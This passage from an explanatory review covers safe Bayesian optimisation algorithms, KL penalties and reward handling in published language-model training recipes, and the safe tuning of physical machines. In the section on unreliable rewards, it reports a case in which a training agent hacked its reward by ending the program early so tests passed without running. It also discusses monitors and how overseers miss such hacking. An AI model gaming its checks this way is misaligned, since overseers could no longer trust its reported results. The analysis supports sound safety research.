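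The guarantee now depends on E and L. If the true limit on the slope in the example were 4, a setting 0.2 away could have a value of 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and be unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope limit from the functions themselves and added 10%, which an engineer can't do with an unknown machine. Estimating L from trials doesn't solve the problem, because those trials already have to be safe. In a shorter paper for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and say engineers have to judge each case separately. The rule also requires a different model of measurement error, because normally distributed noise has no maximum.

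The proof that SafeOpt will eventually find the best reachable setting doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, although they found no such case in their experiments.

Both algorithms search over a grid of settings, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. With ten values per setting, the grid has a thousand combinations for three settings and ten billion for ten settings. Fiedler and colleagues also developed a version of LoSBO that needs no grid and keeps its safety guarantee. On functions of one setting, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a valid multiplier.

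### Accepting a set rate of violations

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that keeps an uncertainty band but requires only that each trial be safe with a chosen probability. If that probability is below 50%, the algorithm even uses the upper end of the band to decide what is safe. It compresses the inputs to fewer dimensions and searches near the best safe point found so far. On a problem with 1,000 inputs, compressed to 50 dimensions, it achieved better results with fewer violations than five other methods. SafeOpt could not expand beyond its starting points on this problem.

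Wei and colleagues' guarantee still assumes that the safety function is drawn at random from the model's Gaussian process, and the test functions met this assumption by design. The requirement also applies to each trial separately, so if each of 100 independent trials has a 90% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is about 0.003%.

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, make no assumption about the safety function. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, applies adaptive conformal prediction to the choice of b. It keeps a running score Δ and updates it after each trial:

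new Δ = old Δ + η × (error − α′)

The error is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. The step size is η, and α′ is set slightly below the tolerated violation rate α. The algorithm then chooses b so that a normal variable lies within b standard deviations of its mean with probability Δ. It sets b to 0 if Δ is 0 or less, and to infinity if Δ is 1 or more. In the latter case, it may try only settings known to be safe at the start.

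Suppose the designer allows 30% of 50 trials to be unsafe, sets η = 2 and starts Δ at 0. Then α′ is 0.276. An unsafe trial raises Δ to 1.45, so the next trial must use a known safe setting. That trial lowers Δ to 0.90, which makes b 1.6. A second safe trial lowers b to 0.45, and a third returns it to 0. The algorithm then treats a setting as safe whenever its estimated safety value is at or above the threshold, with no margin for error.

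The proof relies on the algorithm being able to retreat. Adding up the updates over T trials gives

number of violations = α′T + (final Δ − starting Δ)/η

A violation can happen only while Δ is below 1, so the final Δ is less than 1 + η(1 − α′). Zhang and colleagues choose α′ so that the total number of violations can't exceed αT. The guarantee holds even if the kernel is wrong or ranking settings by σ gives a poor order, but it requires a known safe setting and feedback on safety after every trial.

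If the feedback is noisy, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe unless the measured value is above the threshold by a margin. With 25 trials, a 90% guarantee and normal noise, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. Designers therefore have to know how large the noise can be, or estimate it from samples.

In simulations with noise-free feedback, Zhang and colleagues gave both SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP a length scale three times too long. SafeOpt is meant to have no violations, but its violation rate was above 30% for much of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed below its 30% limit throughout. It also reached 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% around trial 25.

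With the correct kernel and a valid norm, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best value in 20 trials. SAFE-BOCP, with a 10% limit on unsafe trials, reached 84.5%, so it performed no worse in this test. But the limit allowed up to two unsafe trials in each run, which would be unacceptable if one accident could destroy the machine. A slight breach and a disaster also count equally toward the limit, because the error is 1 in both cases.

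With noisy feedback and the wrong kernel, SafeOpt met the safety requirement only when the noise was large. Its formula for b includes the noise level, so noisier measurements made it more cautious. SAFE-BOCP met the requirement at every noise level, and in tests with the correct kernel its performance was within 5% of SafeOpt's.

Zhang and colleagues also used real film ratings, counting a recommendation as unsafe if the user rated it below 4 out of 5. The norm of the function describing a user's taste could not be calculated, so they followed earlier work and set it to 3 for SafeOpt. SafeOpt made unsafe recommendations although its target was zero, while SAFE-BOCP kept them within each limit tested.

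## What deployed systems and published practice show

Reports from developers of commercial language models and engineers who tune real machines are mainly useful for showing which pessimistic schemes people use and why. These developers and engineers can't repeat a run 10,000 times or see the true result of every action, as researchers can in a simulation, and many of them publish little about their methods.

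### KL penalties in published training recipes

Developers have commonly penalised KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes this penalty as a way to limit overoptimisation of a reward model. Five technical reports show how practice has changed: NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Mistral's *Magistral* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025), DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026). All five describe training with versions of group relative policy optimisation, which generates several answers to each question and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

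| Report | KL penalty | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up RL* | Kept, with periodic resets of the reference policy | Keeps long training runs stable and answers varied |
| *Magistral* | Removed | The policy moves far from the reference anyway, and running the reference model costs too much |
| *Olmo 3* | Removed | Allows freer updates, with no overoptimisation or instability |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Kept, but weak or absent in some domains, such as mathematics | Different domains benefit from different strengths |
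| *GLM-5* | Removed from training on reasoning | Speeds up improvement |

These reasons concern performance, stability and cost rather than a limit on harm, so the choices are weak evidence about whether a KL penalty would provide such a limit.

Removing the penalty is easier to justify when the reward is reliable. About 80% of the training prompts for the Olmo 3 reasoning models were tasks whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems and code with tests. Another language model scored the answers to the rest. The finding that training without a penalty caused no overoptimisation therefore comes mostly from tasks where the reward was hard to get wrong.

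Without a KL penalty, the main remaining restraint is clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one update. *GLM-5* sets the upper limit at a 28% increase. But 56 successive increases of 28% make a token a million times as likely, so clipping limits how fast probabilities change but not how much they change in total. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* leaves open whether clipping alone can preserve data coverage.

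Resetting the reference policy also weakens the limit. Suppose each training phase could make an action at most ten times as likely before the reference is reset. After five phases, an action that the original model took once in a million decisions could occur once in ten.

Even a report that a developer kept the penalty does not settle which penalty the training applied. Developers estimate the divergence from sampled tokens, often with a formula called K3. Let r be the reference policy's probability for a token divided by the current policy's. K3 is then

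r − log r − 1

K3's average over the policy's own tokens is the KL divergence, but training uses the gradient. If developers add K3 directly to the training loss, the gradient with respect to the token's log probability is 1 − r, when it should be −log r.

| Token's probability compared with the reference | r | Pressure from K3 in the loss | Correct pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
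| 100 times lower | 100 | −99 | −4.6 |

DeepSeek corrected the formula because the very large pressures in the second case made training unstable. The first case matters more for safety, because the pressure against an unfamiliar action can never exceed 1. On average, using K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one, which is the reverse of the intended direction. If a policy spends half its time on an action that the reference policy never takes, the intended divergence is infinite, but the reverse divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the penalty no longer rules out such actions.

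*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares several versions of the formula by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every version with correct gradients did better than the one that puts K3 in the loss. These tests measured accuracy, so they give developers a reason to fix the formula but do not show how much protection the fix restores.

KL divergence has also returned as a training objective. The last stage of training for GLM-5 is on-policy distillation, in which the model generates answers and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. The training signal is log(π_teacher/π), and its average is minus the KL divergence from the teacher. GLM-5 uses checkpoints from earlier training stages as teachers, to recover skills that later stages had weakened. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing an entire stage of reinforcement learning with this method.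 But if a teacher has learned to exploit its reward, training the model to match that teacher preserves the exploit.

### How developers handle unreliable rewards

Z.ai combines three kinds of reward for general tasks. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that output a score have low variance but are easier to exploit. Language models that write an evaluation are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. Combining the three can reduce the effect of any one fault, but the combination is pessimistic only if disagreement lowers the score. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 on all three, and another scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. Both average 0.8, but a lower confidence bound favours the first because its scores agree.

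For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with a language model that grades its own answers against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but a model that misunderstands a question may make the same mistake when answering and grading, much as the members of an ensemble share errors.

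*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a later model, attributes essentially all the gains to better data and training environments, including more tasks with checkable answers, and reports no new training algorithm. None of the reward systems described in these reports subtracts a penalty for uncertainty in the reward. Developers seem to prefer replacing an unreliable reward rather than penalizing its uncertainty.

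Less is public about how the strongest models are trained. System cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google concentrate on capabilities and safety tests. The companies do not appear to have published the KL coefficients for their current models or said whether training penalises reward uncertainty.

Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward without doing the intended task, occurs in frontier training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who caught agents doing this by monitoring their written reasoning. In one case, an agent learned to pass tests without running them by ending the program early.

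As with the silent teacher in the Mixtral experiment, an ensemble of reward models would probably not have helped, because the tests really did pass. A strong enough KL penalty could have helped. Suppose the reference policy uses the trick once in 10,000 attempts, a pass earns 1, and every other answer earns 0. The optimal policy then uses the trick 69% of the time with λ = 0.1, the value used in the tests of KL estimators, and about 1.5% of the time with λ = 0.2. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether this training run had a KL penalty, so the case is not evidence that pessimism failed.

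### Google DeepMind's assessment

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider two ways to limit how hard a system optimises, quantilizers and satisficers (which take the first action whose value exceeds a threshold). They do not expect either to be a cost-effective safety measure, because both restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where its estimates are sound. Buckman and colleagues make a similar objection to penalties that ignore where the errors are. Shah and colleagues' assessment does not mention KL penalties.

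Shah and colleagues write that most methods of this kind are untested in frontier systems and that more experiments are needed to find out how much they reduce performance. No published work seems to have measured this for quantilization in a frontier system, so any estimate is still a forecast. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' tests on smaller models, where pessimism lowered accuracy with a strong reward model but prevented losses with a weak one. The effect of caution on performance therefore depends on the quality of the reward, which developers may not know.

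*MONA* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, raises a different objection, that a policy's distance from its starting point has no direct connection to how dangerous, hard to supervise or surprising an action is. The point about surprise is debatable. If a policy always takes the same action, its KL divergence from the reference policy is the negative logarithm of the reference policy's probability for that action, a standard measure of surprise. The point about danger is stronger, since a harmless new phrase and a harmful new command can have the same log ratio.

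The paper adds that developers cannot easily choose the right KL coefficient if overseers fail to notice reward hacking. Developers would see the reward rise as they weakened the penalty and would have no visible reason to stop. For quantilization, the main difficulties according to the paper are choosing q and the reference distribution.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose using uncertainty estimates to decide which cases need more training data and which outputs a more resource-intensive monitor should examine. If the monitor can review 1% of outputs, the uncertainty estimate σ has to rank the outputs well, but its scale does not matter. This is easier for an approximate posterior to satisfy than a lower confidence bound, which also depends on the scale of σ, but ranking errors would still send the wrong cases for review.

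### Safe optimisation on physical machines

Engineers have used SafeOpt and related algorithms on real equipment. In 2016 Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause used a version of SafeOpt to tune the controller of a quadrotor drone. They started from a controller that was safe but performed poorly, and reported that the algorithm improved it quickly and safely without human intervention. In 2021 Dominik Baumann and colleagues extended the method with a backup controller that takes over if a trial seems about to fail, so a robot can search for safe settings beyond the region around its starting point. They tested the extended method on hardware.

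Particle accelerators have many more settings. In 2019 Johannes Kirschner and colleagues optimised the beam intensity of the Swiss Free Electron Laser with up to 40 settings. A grid over 40 settings would be too large to evaluate, so their algorithm searches along one line at a time. They reported that it stayed within the machine's safety limits.

Yanan Sui and colleagues reported in 2018 that a related algorithm had safely and effectively chosen settings for spinal cord stimulation in clinical experiments.

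These studies are good evidence that the algorithms can work with noisy measurements and real equipment. They do not test the theorem, because SafeOpt implementations use heuristic multipliers such as b = 2. Fiedler and colleagues cite the quadrotor, accelerator and backup-controller studies as examples of this practice. They infer that the experiments in the original SafeOpt paper also used a heuristic, although that paper does not give the exact settings.

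The number of runs is another limitation. Fiedler and colleagues explain that every trial of a controller means operating the machine for a while, which takes time and causes wear, so engineers try to use as few trials as possible. Suppose that they complete 30 independent tuning runs without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^30. The highest rate compatible with it at 95% confidence is given by

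(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

Thirty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, engineers would need 299 clean runs, and to show that it is below 0.1%, they would need 2,995.

SafeOpt's guarantee limits the probability of any unsafe trial during a whole run, so the right unit for testing it is a complete run. If a team tunes one aircraft once and all 30 trials are safe, it has one clean run. On its own, that result is compatible with failures in up to 95% of runs.

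Clean runs also do little to distinguish a valid multiplier from a heuristic. An algorithm that fails in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of completing 30 without a failure, and one that fails in 3.95%, the average for b = 2 in simulation, still has a 30% chance. Thirty clean runs are therefore only about 2.5 times as likely with the first algorithm as with the second. If all the runs used the same machine, they are also weak evidence about a machine whose safety measure changes more abruptly.

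Failures can be much more informative. If the true rate were 1%, two or more failures in 30 runs would occur with only 3.6% probability, so seeing them would be a strong reason to doubt the claimed limit. Observation can expose a bad bound fairly quickly, but a clean record mostly shows that the scheme was usable and that accidents were not very frequent.

Engineers could learn more from the same runs by recording how often a measurement falls below its predicted lower bound, after allowing for noise. A bound can fail without causing an accident, so these failures would give earlier warning. But this checks only the settings the algorithm tries. A false bound matters most for settings that are actually unsafe, and engineers cannot check those without risking an accident.
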